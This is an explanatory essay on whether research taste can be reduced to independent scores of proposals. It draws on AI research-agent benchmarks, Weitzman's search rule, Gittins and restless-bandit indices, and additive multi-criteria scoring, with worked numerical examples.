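# Whether research taste can be split into separate rankings of proposals

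## What it means to split research taste into separate judgments

Research taste is the judgment of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results, and of when to continue a line of work or stop. Scientists tend to speak of it as a single ability that a good research director develops over years. Funding panels instead collect proposals (descriptions of possible projects, written before the work begins), score each one, and fund the highest-scoring ones first. AI developers have begun to try the same method with AI systems as the scorers. We don't yet know whether such scores could replace the director's judgment, but a small example shows what that would take.

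A team of three studies how to clean web text before training small language models on it. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue and answer text. The team has 1,000 hours of computing time left this quarter and three proposals, each needing 500 hours. One would remove pages that repeat each other's wording. Another would remove pages that repeat each other's meaning, even in different words. The third would keep every page and change their order in training. The team also has a half-finished filter for discarding low-quality pages, which has used 600 hours on four training runs and needs another 500. The remaining time covers two of these four projects.

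So the team must decide what to pursue based only on the written proposals. It must decide whether to persist with the filter, whose early runs disappointed. It must also recognise when to abandon anything it starts and free the remaining hours. The choice between persisting and abandoning recurs after every result, and people err in both directions. They drop a sound idea after one bad run, or they continue with a poor one because they have already put so much into it. AI systems have trouble with this too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that their agents settled on unpromising approaches too quickly. The researchers had seen this in trial runs and had therefore set a minimum time for early exploration.

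### Which decisions count as taste

Writers disagree about how many of these decisions belong to taste. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, defines it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Wei, in *Practicing AI research*, also equates it with coming up with a topic or choosing one, and lists designing and executing experiments as a separate skill. On this narrow usage, the team exercises taste when it picks among its three proposals, but its later decisions about the filter fall outside taste. A broader usage includes every open-ended decision during a project with no obvious way to find the right answer, such as which odd result to investigate or when to leave a line of inquiry alone. People who prefer the broader usage often distinguish strategic taste (which problem to work on) from tactical taste (how to approach it).

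The benchmarks of 2026, standard tests for comparing AI models, also differ in what they mean by research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. However, it fixes the problem and tests only design and interpretation, and it lists problem selection among the things it leaves out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) defines taste as judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their outcomes are known, and gives the AI system a recent paper from which it must find its own question. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), taste covers what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *IdeaTaste* scores it by how closely AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, match what human researchers in the same field published in 2026. Using the field's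 later choices as the standard makes taste easier to measure but penalizes good ideas that the field has not yet taken up. To allow for this, *IdeaTaste* also had experts review the proposals that no human paper matched.

None of those three definitions includes deciding when to stop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far the company has automated its own research, defines taste as choosing important problems, deciding which findings to believe, and recognising when an approach will lead nowhere. The research group Epoch AI has sorted more than sixty tasks in AI research and development into six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies these categories to its own staff's work and describes "Decide" as choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources, which are nearly the same decisions that the team of three faces. None of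 the three benchmarks covers all of these decisions, and a model could do very well on a benchmark that supplies the problem but still be a poor guide to the team's first decision.

### The strong claim and its denial

A candidate is anything the team could work on next. Its description, *x*, is the text of a proposal or, for a half-finished project, a statement of where the project now stands. A scoring rule *s*, fixed in advance, turns each description into a number *s(x)*. The team always works on the candidate with the highest score, and scores again whenever a description changes. The strong claim is that, for some rule *s*, the expected value of the team's results over its whole budget is at least as high as it would be under a good research director. The rule doesn't have to match the director's every choice, since two good directors will often differ.

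The claim has content when the score *s* gives a candidate depends only on that candidate's description. If *s* could use any information, the claim would be empty, because *s* could assign a 1 to whatever the director would have picked and a 0 to the rest. Some practical advice takes the form of such a rule. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends ordering the tasks within an uncertain project by how informative each is per unit of time. This is a scoring rule for tasks, but Steinhardt offers it as a way to work faster and doesn't claim that it could replace a director.

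The opposing view is that good direction depends on a project's history and on knowledge that people gain only by doing the research. On this view, a good director would sometimes choose differently in two situations even though the candidates have the same descriptions in both, because earlier attempts went differently or someone learned something while running them. A rule that uses only the descriptions gives the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in at least one.

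One of the two grounds for this view is easier to answer than the other. If the rule lacks only history, the history can be added to the description. The dispute is then only about how long the description has to be, and one can test it by giving a judge the history and seeing whether the judge's choices improve. Knowledge that nobody can fully write down, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit, cannot be added in this way.

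Olah offers support for both sides. In one exercise, a researcher writes down a list of ideas and has a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, as a quick substitute for the months it would take to try them. Each score is independent of the other ideas on the list. In the same note, Olah warns that nobody can have research taste in a vacuum, and that theoretical knowledge is not enough without "research intimacy", which comes from working on actual projects. The two points are consistent because the mentor already has that intimacy, but the exercise therefore doesn't show that someone without the mentor's experience could have reached the same scores.

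### Four places to cut

People who speak of decomposing taste may have any of four cuts in mind:

- between proposals: score each proposal without regard to the others;
- between criteria: score importance, feasibility, novelty and so on separately, then combine the scores by a fixed rule;
- between moments: make each decision afresh from how things stand now, without the history of the project;
- between choosing and doing: let one person or program choose the experiments and another, the executor, carry them out.

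The team's quarter shows that splitting by criteria and splitting between proposals can succeed or fail independently. Suppose a panel marks the three new proposals for importance, feasibility and novelty, and the marks add up to 8 for the project on repeated wording, 7 for the one on repeated meaning and 6 for the one on page order. Suppose also that each total is exactly what the project would be worth if the team did nothing else, so splitting by criteria has worked perfectly. If the team funds the top two, it gets both projects on repetition. Their scores add up to 15, but most pages that repeat a meaning also repeat the wording, so the pair is worth perhaps 9. The projects on wording and page order are unrelated, so together they would have been worth 14. Splitting between proposals has therefore failed. The team could fix this by finishing the wording project and then rescoring the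 one on meaning, but the new score would depend on the wording project's results, so it would no longer be independent.

The reverse also happens, as the page-order proposal shows. Its question matters for very large models, which the team cannot afford to train. The team can afford to run the study on a small model, but few people would care about the answer. A judge asked only about importance thinks of the large models and gives a high mark, while a judge asked only about feasibility thinks of the small model and also gives a high mark. Adding or multiplying the marks does not fix this, because each is a fair mark for a different project. One person reading the whole proposal would see the problem at once, without looking at any other proposal.

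The filter example shows how the cut between moments can lose information. The filter's four runs scored 3, 2 and 1 points worse than a model trained on unfiltered text, and then 0.3 points better. Every repair helped, so another 500 hours looks reasonable. If the same results had come in the opposite order, every change after the first run would have done harm. A summary that gives only the number of runs, the hours spent and the best result so far would be identical in both cases, so anyone deciding afresh from it would have to treat them alike. An outsider with the full list of results could tell the two cases apart without having run anything, so the cut between choosing and doing may be safe here even though the cut between moments is not.

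Advice to researchers differs on whether to reconsider their direction or persist with it. To counter sunk costs, Olah suggests setting aside a week or two every year or two to list the most promising directions and ask what one would work on if starting from scratch. This deliberately separates the current judgment from earlier ones. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) instead contains instructions for AI agents to adopt a distinct research taste and devise a policy for keeping it through the next failed experiment. The instructions cite Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on deep learning for years before it was widely recognised. His history was worth holding on to, but people remember it because the bet paid off. Plenty of researchers must have held on just as long to ideas that never worked, and a policy of persistence would have served them badly.

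The last split can fail even when the files are complete. Suppose the engineer who ran the fourth trial looks through the discarded pages, notices that the filter throws out nearly every page containing a table, and suspects that this accounts for most of the remaining loss. The report form has no space for suspicions, so a director who works from reports can have all four results in the right order and still lack the best reason to continue. A better form would fix this case, but it would not help if the engineer had only a feel for how such filters go wrong and nothing definite to enter. Jaffe and Sherburn built their test around this split. One model, the Researcher, describes experiments without ever seeing the code, and another, the Coder, implements them and reports back. Under this arrangement, the best model used computing time more efficiently than the best human experts.

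"Does taste decompose?" is therefore four questions, and the strong claim requires a yes to only two of them. Scores must be independent, and the present description of a candidate must contain whatever matters from its past. The criteria don't have to be separate, since *s(x)* could be a single overall impression. The person who scores can also do the experiments, as long as what that person learns is added to the description.

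### Research agents and language-model judges

Much of the recent evidence comes from two kinds of research agent, those that only write proposals and those that also test them. A research agent is a language model in a program that lets it repeatedly take actions such as searching the literature, running code and reading the output, and decide what to do next. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' study only write proposals. They take one action at a time and occasionally summarize their work in notes, so even a short task builds up a history. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings over 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

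A language-model judge only receives some text and a question about it, then gives an answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used such judges in two ways to test whether models share the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. In one, the model reads two proposals side by side and estimates how likely each is to be the better one. In the other, it reads and scores a single proposal, and the experimenters infer its preferences by comparing scores. Only the second method judges each proposal separately, because a side-by-side judge can weigh one against the other.

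The same model can either propose experiments or judge them. Kanke had agents study a recent paper and its code, search the literature, and then propose and rank five small experiments. A fresh copy of each model ranked the same five using only the paper and short written descriptions of the experiments. If the agent ranked them better than its copy did, the advantage would have to come from something the descriptions leave out.

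Whether research taste can be split into separate rankings matters for AI because companies still leave the choice of research direction largely to people. OpenAI states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, even as agents take on more of the coding. If ranking is enough, a laboratory could also hand direction to AI judges that each answer one bounded question, and no AI system would need to keep track of a project's aims and history for months. This possibility is central to an older debate about whether advanced AI should take the form of separate services. If ranking falls short, the laboratory must either keep people in charge of direction or give it to agents that remember what they have tried and act on it over long periods.

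Putting agents in the team's position would be a fairly direct test. Kanke proposes something close to this as a next study, in which an agent would divide a fixed research budget among its own experiments and could revise the division after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget for comparison. In the study Kanke ran, an executor attempted every experiment whatever its rank, so the agents never had to give up one experiment to run another.

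## When the mathematics lets each project be scored on its own

For some idealised research problems, no plan does better on average than scoring each project separately and working on whichever scores highest. Economists and probability theorists proved this in the 1970s and 1980s. Their results are the best support for the strong claim, but they depend on strict conditions. Small numerical examples show what goes wrong, and how much is lost, when a list of projects violates one of these conditions.

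### Weitzman's search rule

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines a research department that wants a cheaper way to make a commodity. Several technologies might provide one. The department knows what each would cost to develop, but learns how much it would save only after developing it. It can stop at any time and will use only the best technology it has found. Weitzman also describes the problem as Pandora paying to open boxes one at a time and keeping the best prize, and researchers call it the Pandora's box problem.

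In the simplest version, a project costs *c* and pays *V* with probability *p*, and otherwise pays nothing. Its score *z* is the value of a result already in hand at which the project stops being worth trying. With *z* in hand, a success improves the researcher's position by *V* − *z*, so the expected improvement is *p*(*V* − *z*). Setting this equal to the cost gives

*c* = *p*(*V* − *z*), and therefore *z* = *V* − *c*/*p*.

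The rule is to try the project with the highest *z* first, and to stop once the best result so far is worth more than the *z* of every untried project. If a project can have many outcomes *X*, its score *z* is the solution to *c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)], where E is the average over the outcomes.

| Project | Cost *c* | Chance *p* | Payoff *V* | Expected profit | Score *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
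| A | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 2 | 20 |

B goes first, although its expected profit is half of A's. Comparing the best plan from each start confirms this. Starting with B costs 1. One time in ten, B pays 30 and the search ends. Otherwise the researcher turns to A, which is worth 4. This plan is worth −1 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6. Starting with A also costs 1. If A pays 10, B is still worth trying, because it raises the expected total from 10 to −1 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If A fails, B is worth 2. This plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5.

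The difference of 0.1 arises because anyone who starts with A always goes on to try B, while anyone who starts with B can skip A if B succeeds. That happens one time in ten and saves a cost of 1. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, explains a similar example in the same way, noting that the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the riskier box first.

Weitzman's own example is more lopsided. One technology, alpha, is cheaper and quicker to develop than its rival, omega, and has a higher average payoff, a better worst case and less variance. Omega has only a 20% chance of working, but would then save 240, while alpha would save at most 100. The best plan starts with omega and is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha. The score depends on how good the good outcomes are, but not on how bad the outcomes below *z* are,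 since the researcher would not use those results anyway.

This kind of score ranks projects by which to try next, not by how much each is worth. Removing A from the list lowers the value of the best plan from 5.6 to 2, while removing B lowers it only to 4. A team that could do only one of them should therefore pick A, even though it has the lower score. Weitzman points out that the rule does not determine which projects to open when there is a limit on how many. A panel that funds the top ten proposals out of fifty faces such a limit, so it has to choose the ten by another method before the rule can put them in order.

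### The Gittins index

Each of Weitzman's projects finishes in one go, whereas most research succeeds or fails gradually. In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones proved the corresponding result for gradual projects. It concerns the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each project has a state *x*, which contains everything known about it. A period of work on the project yields a reward *r*(*x*) and moves it to a new state, partly by chance. Later rewards count for less, because a reward *t* periods from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

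The Gittins index of a project in state *x* is

*G*(*x*) = max over τ of E[*r*(*x*₀) + γ*r*(*x*₁) + … + γ^(τ−1) *r*(*x*_(τ−1))] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)].

Here *x*₀ is the present state, and τ is the time at which the researcher quits, after at least one period. The decision to quit may depend on the results so far. The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to that point, and the denominator is the expected discounted time. The index is thus the best average rate of return that a researcher free to quit can get from the project.

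The freedom to quit a project can change the ranking. Suppose a safe project yields results worth 2 a month, indefinitely. A risky one yields −1 in its first month, and then, with even odds, either 3 a month or nothing. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 per month. Someone who sticks with the risky project regardless earns a discounted average of 1.25 a month, which is less than 2. Someone who quits after a bad first month collects the same expected discounted reward, 12.5, but spends an expected 5.5 discounted months on the project instead of 10. The index is therefore 12.5/5.5, or about 2.27, which is more than 2, so the risky project goes first. The total rewards give the same order, since trying the risky project and falling back on the safe one if necessary is worth 21.5, while taking the safe project from the start is worth 20.

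In *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, Banks and Sundaram (1994) state the theorem that working in every period on the project with the highest current index maximises the expected discounted total. A project's index depends only on that project and the discount rate.

The researcher needs no separate rule for stopping. After its first month, the risky project has an index of either 3 or 0. At 3 it stays ahead of the safe project. At 0 it falls behind, and the researcher drops it. The index therefore has to use the project's own history, which tells the researcher which of the two states it is in. For the half-finished filter in the team's example, *x* would have to include the order of the four results as well as the best of them. The 600 hours already spent would matter only through what those runs revealed. What happened in other projects doesn't affect the index because, by assumption,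 it gives no information about this project, and this project doesn't change while it waits.

Scully and Terenin (2025) show in *The Gittins Index* that Weitzman's rule is a special case of the index. Both score an uncertain project by how large a sure sum must be before one would rather take the sum. The method also covers projects with a cheap first look and an expensive second one, so it can handle a pilot experiment that informs only its own project. Without discounting, the same policy is optimal for someone who wants to finish several projects instead of one. It can also handle some restrictions on which results to keep together, such as at most one per topic. The team's two overlapping proposals on repeated text might fit that pattern if the second adds almost nothing once the first has worked.

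Research also creates new projects, which Weitzman had listed among the things the 1979 model left out. Whittle (1981), in *Arm-Acquiring Bandits*, proved that the Gittins policy remains optimal when new projects continually appear. In 1988, Gideon Weiss extended this to branching bandits, in which a period of work on a project can replace it with several new ones. A project's score then has to include the value of whatever it may lead to. A study that would produce little of value itself but open up five good follow-ups can get a high score without being compared with its competitors.

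Scully and Terenin note that the policy is no longer optimal if new projects can arrive arbitrarily rather than in a fixed random pattern. Weiss's proof also requires each project to have finitely many possible states. New projects must be independent of those already on the list, so the theorem doesn't cover a follow-up that makes a rival proposal obsolete.

### Ordering the steps of a single project

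In Weitzman's problem one good result is enough, but a single project often fails if any one of its steps fails. Steinhardt's advice to do the most informative tasks first then becomes the definite rule of ordering the steps by their chance of failure per hour, from highest to lowest.

Suppose one step takes 2 hours and succeeds 80% of the time, while another takes 10 hours and succeeds 50% of the time. Starting with the short step takes 2 hours, plus another 10 if it succeeds, so the expected time is 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 hours. The reverse order takes 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 hours. The short step has a failure chance of 0.2/2 = 0.10 per hour and the long one 0.5/10 = 0.05, so under the rule the short step goes first. That order has the lower expected time, even though the long step is more likely to fail.

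The rule follows from comparing two neighbouring steps. Putting step 1 before step 2 saves time when *t*₁ + *p*₁*t*₂ is less than *t*₂ + *p*₂*t*₁, which rearranges to (1 − *p*₁)/*t*₁ > (1 − *p*₂)/*t*₂. Each side involves only one step, so each step has its own score. If the steps are independent, sorting them from highest score to lowest gives the best order, because any order that violates the rule has two neighbours that one can swap to save time. Steinhardt's warning that this method would require comparing all *K*! possible orders of *K* steps is too pessimistic in that case.

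Steinhardt also gives a second version, in which a step can fail at any moment instead of only at the end. A step that takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *p* then has a failure rate of ln(1/*p*)/*t*, and steps are sorted with the highest rate first. The two versions can produce different orders. Steinhardt compares a 30-minute task that succeeds 90% of the time with a 4-hour task that succeeds 40% of the time. If failures appear only at the end, the short task should go first, because starting with it saves an expected 24 minutes, while starting with the long one saves 18. If failures can appear at any moment, the long task should go first by a small margin. The order therefore depends on when failures would appear as well as how likely they are, and proposals rarely include that timing.

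Weitzman's rule has a matching special case. If every project on the list would give the same result, such as the same missing proof, then *V* is the same for all of them, and ranking by *V* − *c*/*p* amounts to ranking by *p*/*c*, the chance of success per unit of cost. Because one success is enough, the projects with the highest ratio come first, whereas if every step had to succeed, the likely failures would come first.

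### Projects that inform each other

All of these results assume that the outcome of one project gives no information about another. Suppose instead that A and B are a different pair of projects, each costing 4. Exactly one of them will pay 10, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. A pilot experiment, C, costs 1, pays nothing, and reveals which one will pay.

Scored separately, A and B each get 10 − 4/0.5 = 2. C always yields 0, so it scores 0 − 1 = −1. Doing nothing scores 0, which puts C last, and a researcher who follows the scores never runs it.

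Yet the best plan begins with C. The researcher pays 1, learns which project works, pays 4 for it and collects 10, for a certain net gain of 5. Someone who starts with A pays 4 for an even chance of 10. If A fails, B is certain to work and is worth 6. Starting with A is therefore worth −4 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 on average.

The loss grows with more candidates. If exactly one of four such projects will succeed, the best plan without the pilot is worth nothing, because the cost of the failures cancels, on average, the gain from the success. With a pilot that identifies the right project, the best plan is still worth 5. Each project's separate score is 10 − 4/0.25 = −6, so a panel that followed the scores would fund none of the four and would also reject the pilot.

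No formula can score C correctly from C's description alone. If A and B are not on the list, C is a waste of money and its score has to be below 0. If they are on the list, C should go first, so its score has to be above A's, which is itself above 0 because A is worth trying even when nothing else is available. C's description is the same in both cases, so the formula would give it the same score in both, and no score can be both below 0 and above A's. Weitzman foresaw this difficulty. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, one should first open a box whose reward is strongly correlated with others, but he could see no simple rule for doing so outside the most elementary cases.

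One partial remedy is to rescore everything after each result. If A fails, the researcher learns that B is certain to succeed, and B's score rises from 2 to 6. Scully and Terenin discuss this approach for Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding good settings of an expensive system in few trials. They say such scores account for correlations from the past but disregard correlations in the future. In benchmarks they reproduce, the rescored index matched or beat most competing methods. But in those problems any trial may turn up the best setting, so there is less need for a trial whose only use is to inform the others. In the pilot example, rescoring leaves C at −1 throughout.

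A more realistic kind of dependence arises when nobody knows how hard the problem is. In Wu (2026), *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, a researcher tries to solve one problem and can pay at any time to think up a new approach. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and only work on a valid one can produce a breakthrough, which arrives at some rate per unit of time. If the researcher knows that rate, the Gittins theorem applies, and the best policy is to spend a fixed amount of effort on each approach, move on, and never return.

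If the researcher doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard, a failure could mean that the approach is flawed, or that it is valid but the problem is hard. Fruitless work on a second approach makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the earlier failure of the first becomes weaker evidence against it. With Wu's illustrative numbers, one unit of failed work on the second approach raises the chance that the first is valid from about 20.1% to 20.8%. The change is small, but the same failures also lower the expected value of thinking up a new approach. The best policy is then to work on the first approach for a while, give the second the same amount of effort, and return to both before thinking up a third. The model therefore supports researchers' common practice of returning to shelved ideas.

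Separate scoring works for part of Wu's model. Among the approaches already known, the best one to work on is always the one that has received the least effort so far, which can be checked from that approach's own record. But the decision to look for a new approach depends on the whole history. Weitzman's rule can also hold when searchers learn as they go. In *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) proved that a simple reservation price (Weitzman's term for the score *z*) for each alternative remains optimal under a large class of learning rules. So someone who objects to separate scores needs a case in which what researchers learn changes the right order, not just evidence that they learn during the search.

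### Switching, waiting and working in parallel

Switching projects also carries a penalty. People have to reread their notes and rebuild their code, and they forget what they were about to try. Banks and Sundaram proved that with such a penalty, no index is optimal in general, even if the penalty is the same for every project and the index can depend on which project is under way.

The safe and risky projects from before show why. Suppose the researcher is working on the safe project, worth 2 a month, and would incur a penalty of 5 for returning to it after leaving. The researcher can move without penalty to either the risky project or a dull one that yields a guaranteed 2.1 a month.

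- Choosing between the dull project and the current one, the researcher should take the dull one, for a total of 21 against 20. The cost of coming back is irrelevant, because nobody would come back.
- Choosing between the current project and the risky one, the researcher should stay. The risky one might fail, and the return would then cost 5, so trying it is worth only 19.25.
- Choosing between the risky project and the dull one, the researcher should try the risky one first, since its index is 2.27.

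The dull project beats the current one, the current one beats the risky one, and the risky one beats the dull one, so no single set of scores can reproduce the ranking. Weitzman's rule avoids this problem because Pandora pays for each box only once and can return to an open box for free. As a partial remedy, the later paper *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* computes two numbers for each project, one for continuing it and one for switching to it, but together they only partially characterise the best policy.

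Projects can also change while nobody is working on them. A rival may publish first, or a new tool may make a hard study easy. The Gittins theorem requires that idle projects not change. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026), a review, traces the study of "restless" projects to Peter Whittle, who dropped that requirement in 1988. Suppose one study is worth 10 whenever the team does it, and another is worth 8 this month and nothing afterwards because a competitor is about to publish. A team that ranks them by value does the first and loses the second. Reversing the order gets both, for a total slightly below 18 because the first study is delayed.

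A score can take account of this if it measures what the team would lose by leaving the project alone. Whittle's index for restless projects does this by finding the payment that would make the team equally willing to work on the project or let it wait. The index needs only information about the project itself, so this failure is milder than the one with the pilot. Still, the index is not optimal in general. Bertsimas and Niño-Mora (1994), in *Restless bandits, linear programming relaxations and a primal-dual index heuristic*, note that solving the problem exactly is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient method to solve every case. They offer a priority index as an approximation.

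Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, considered a funder who must work on exactly *m* of *n* restless projects at a time. They showed that when *m* and *n are both large*, the funder's best reward per project is almost the same as if the limit of *m* only had to hold on average. Under that looser limit, the problem splits into a separate calculation for each project. The result is therefore of some use to a national funding agency but of little use to a team with four projects.

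Separate scores can fail when a team runs several projects at once, even if the projects are independent and don't change while they wait. Suppose a team has room for two projects, must start both now, and will use only the better result. Two safe proposals are each certain to give a result worth 6, and two risky ones each have an independent, even chance of giving 10. The safe pair is worth 6 and the risky pair 7.5, but one of each is worth 8. Any separate score gives identical proposals identical numbers, so unless all four tie, the top two are either both safe or both risky. *Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich, 2015) considers dependent projects where, as with A and B above, only one of the two can succeed and nobody knows which. Running both at once costs more but can produce more data, so the case for starting either one depends on what the researcher does with the other.

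Results may also be worth more together than apart. If a new filter and a new ordering of pages each use resources worth 2, and their results are worth 1 separately but 10 together, each project scores −1 alone while the pair scores 6. The team could score the pair as a single candidate. This is sensible with a handful of proposals, and good proposals are often such bundles. But twenty proposals have more than a million combinations, and someone has to notice which ones deserve a score.

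Finally, researchers can adopt an idea without testing it. The team could skip the study and start training on reordered pages. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that with this option both the best order and the best stopping point can differ from Weitzman's, because the choice between testing an idea and just adopting it depends on how good the alternatives are.

### Which of these conditions real research meets

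The conditions can hold even when projects take many steps, early results are noisy, and finished work suggests new questions. But researchers routinely violate some of them, probably independence most of all, since the projects in one laboratory usually share data, methods and assumptions. Steinhardt describes spending months on different approaches to a problem before realising that all of them were failing for the same reason, although he says the evidence had been there within a couple of weeks. Scoring the approaches separately would have meant treating each failure as evidence about that approach alone. Tools are another example, since the value of a script that speeds up ten later experiments depends almost entirely on which experiments the team goes on to run.

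A fixed budget also violates the assumptions of the Gittins theorem, which requires an endless future in which each period counts for a constant fraction of the one before. The team's quarter ends on a fixed date. Near that date, there is less reason to try something risky for what it might lead to, but the index doesn't depend on the date. Practical methods for fixed budgets compare candidates with one another instead of scoring each one on its own. Successive halving, for example, starts many candidates and repeatedly drops the weaker half.

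The theorems also assume that the researcher knows *p*, *V* and *c*, or at least has correct odds for them, and estimating these is the hardest part of the judgment. Nobody really knows them for a proposal with a one-in-ten chance of success. In Weitzman's setting, B ranks above A only if its chance of success is above about 4.5%, and few people could tell a 4% idea from a 10% one by reading about it. Someone would still need taste to estimate the numbers, even with a perfect rule for combining them.

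However, a rule that isn't optimal may be good enough. The strong claim requires separate scores to do as well as a good research director, and directors aren't optimal either. Putting A before B in the first example loses 0.1 out of 5.6 (less than 2%). Ignoring the pilot loses 1 out of 5 with two candidate projects and everything with four. The loss from violating the conditions can therefore range from slight to total, and the theorems don't establish where a typical laboratory falls in that range.

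*Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific labs divide resources among projects, provides a little evidence from practice. It models the labs' choices with a modified index that adds a bonus for uncertainty. In its simulations, the labs would have produced substantially less work and received fewer citations if they had not explored. This suggests labs value projects partly for what they might learn from them, as the index theory recommends. But it doesn't show that the labs scored their projects separately, because a director who thought about the whole portfolio would also explore.

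### Scoring a proposal by what it reveals about the others

A natural response to the pilot example is that C's score was wrong because it left out the value of what C reveals. Decision theorists call this the value of information, meaning how much better the best plan is with an answer than without it. The best plan would be worth 6 if the researcher already knew which of A and B works, and it is worth 4 otherwise, so the information is worth 2. Subtracting 1 for running C leaves a net gain of 1, so C should go first.

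*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) turns this idea into a general method. For each possible action, it computes how much the next observation would reveal, on average, about which action is best, and weighs this against what the researcher gives up by not taking the best-looking action now. In simple examples, the method does much better than several standard ones. Some of these, such as Thompson sampling, choose only actions that might turn out to be the best, so they would never choose C, which is certain to yield no reward.

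A and C provide the same information, because A also reveals which project works: if A fails, B must succeed. C is cheaper, so a rule of "most information per unit of cost" would choose it. It would still choose C if C cost 3, but starting with C would then be worth only 3, against 4 for starting with A, because A also has an even chance of winning the prize. The correct test is to compare C's cost with the full value of its information, which is 2. C is worth running only if it costs less than that.

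This still lets someone make a ranked list and work from the top, but the scores are no longer independent. C's 2 points for information depend entirely on A and B. If another laboratory announces tomorrow that A works, C is worth nothing, even though its description has not changed. Whoever assigns the scores has to see the whole list, understand how the projects bear on one another, and score them again after every result.

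Defenders of ranking could fairly reply that the list can go into the description, just as a project's history can. But taken far enough, this brings back the empty version of the claim. Each candidate's score becomes the value of the best plan that starts with it, and computing that score means solving the whole problem that the scores were supposed to break up. An intermediate claim with some content would be that a judge who sees the list, the results so far and a short note on how the projects are related can rank the next steps about as well as someone who has worked on the projects. The mathematics doesn't settle whether this is true, because in every one of these models the researcher already knows how the projects are related, whereas in a real laboratory somebody has to work that out.

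## Scoring a proposal criterion by criterion, and how far judges agree

Weitzman's rule and the Gittins index both use a project's cost, its chance of success and its payoff. Reviewers have none of these numbers when they read a proposal. They usually mark it on a few criteria, such as importance, tractability (how likely a competent team is to finish the work) and novelty, and someone then combines the marks. The strong claim doesn't require separate marks, but they are easier to check and to divide among several judges. Decades of research on expert judgment also suggest that combining them by formula often gives better predictions.

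### When marks can be added

An additive score has the form

*S* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where *u*₁ is the proposal's mark on the first criterion, *w*₁ is the weight of that criterion, and so on. It measures a proposal's value correctly only if the value of a gain on one criterion doesn't depend on the level of another. One more mark for tractability has to be worth as much for a trivial question as for an important one.

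An interaction between criteria doesn't by itself rule out separate marks. In research, being able to finish a study matters more when people care about the answer. If a project has value *V* if it succeeds, and succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is *pV*. Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.4 then adds 2 when *V* is 10 and 20 when *V* is 100. But log(*pV*) = log *p* + log *V*, and taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the projects. One judge could therefore estimate *p* and another *V*, and adding the logarithms of their estimates would give the same ranking as multiplying the estimates.

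An additive score cannot always reproduce a ranking by expected payoff minus cost. Suppose one project pays 10 and costs 3, while another pays 6 and costs 1, and both have the same chance of success. If that chance is 0.9, the first project is worth 9 − 3 = 6 and the second 5.4 − 1 = 4.4. If it is 0.3, the first is worth 0 and the second 0.8, so the order reverses. An additive score cannot reproduce this reversal, because changing the chance of success changes both projects' scores by the same amount. It can reproduce a ranking by expected payoff per unit of cost, because log(*pV*/*c*) is a sum of separate terms for chance of success, payoff and cost. More generally, the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that with three or more criteria, and given some technical conditions, an additive score can reproduce a ranking if the trade-off between any two criteria never depends on the others.

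Fatal flaws are harder to account for in a total. An experiment that cannot test its hypothesis is worth nothing, however important the question, but on a scale from 1 to 5, top marks for importance and novelty can outweigh a 1 for soundness. Panels can avoid this by first rejecting unsound proposals and adding marks only for the rest. Screening of this kind does not help with the study of page order, because its marks for importance and feasibility describe two different projects.

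### The same marks and opposite rankings

Two judges can agree on every mark and still disagree about which proposal is better if they weight the criteria differently. Here the judges agree on the marks for proposals A and B, but one puts most weight on importance and the other on tractability.

| Proposal | Importance | Tractability | Novelty | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
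|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The weights don't have to be this far apart for judges to disagree. A comes first whenever the weight on importance is more than 1.5 times the weight on tractability. If novelty stays at 0.2, a judge who gives importance 0.50 prefers A and one who gives it 0.45 prefers B, and the two might never notice that their priorities differ.

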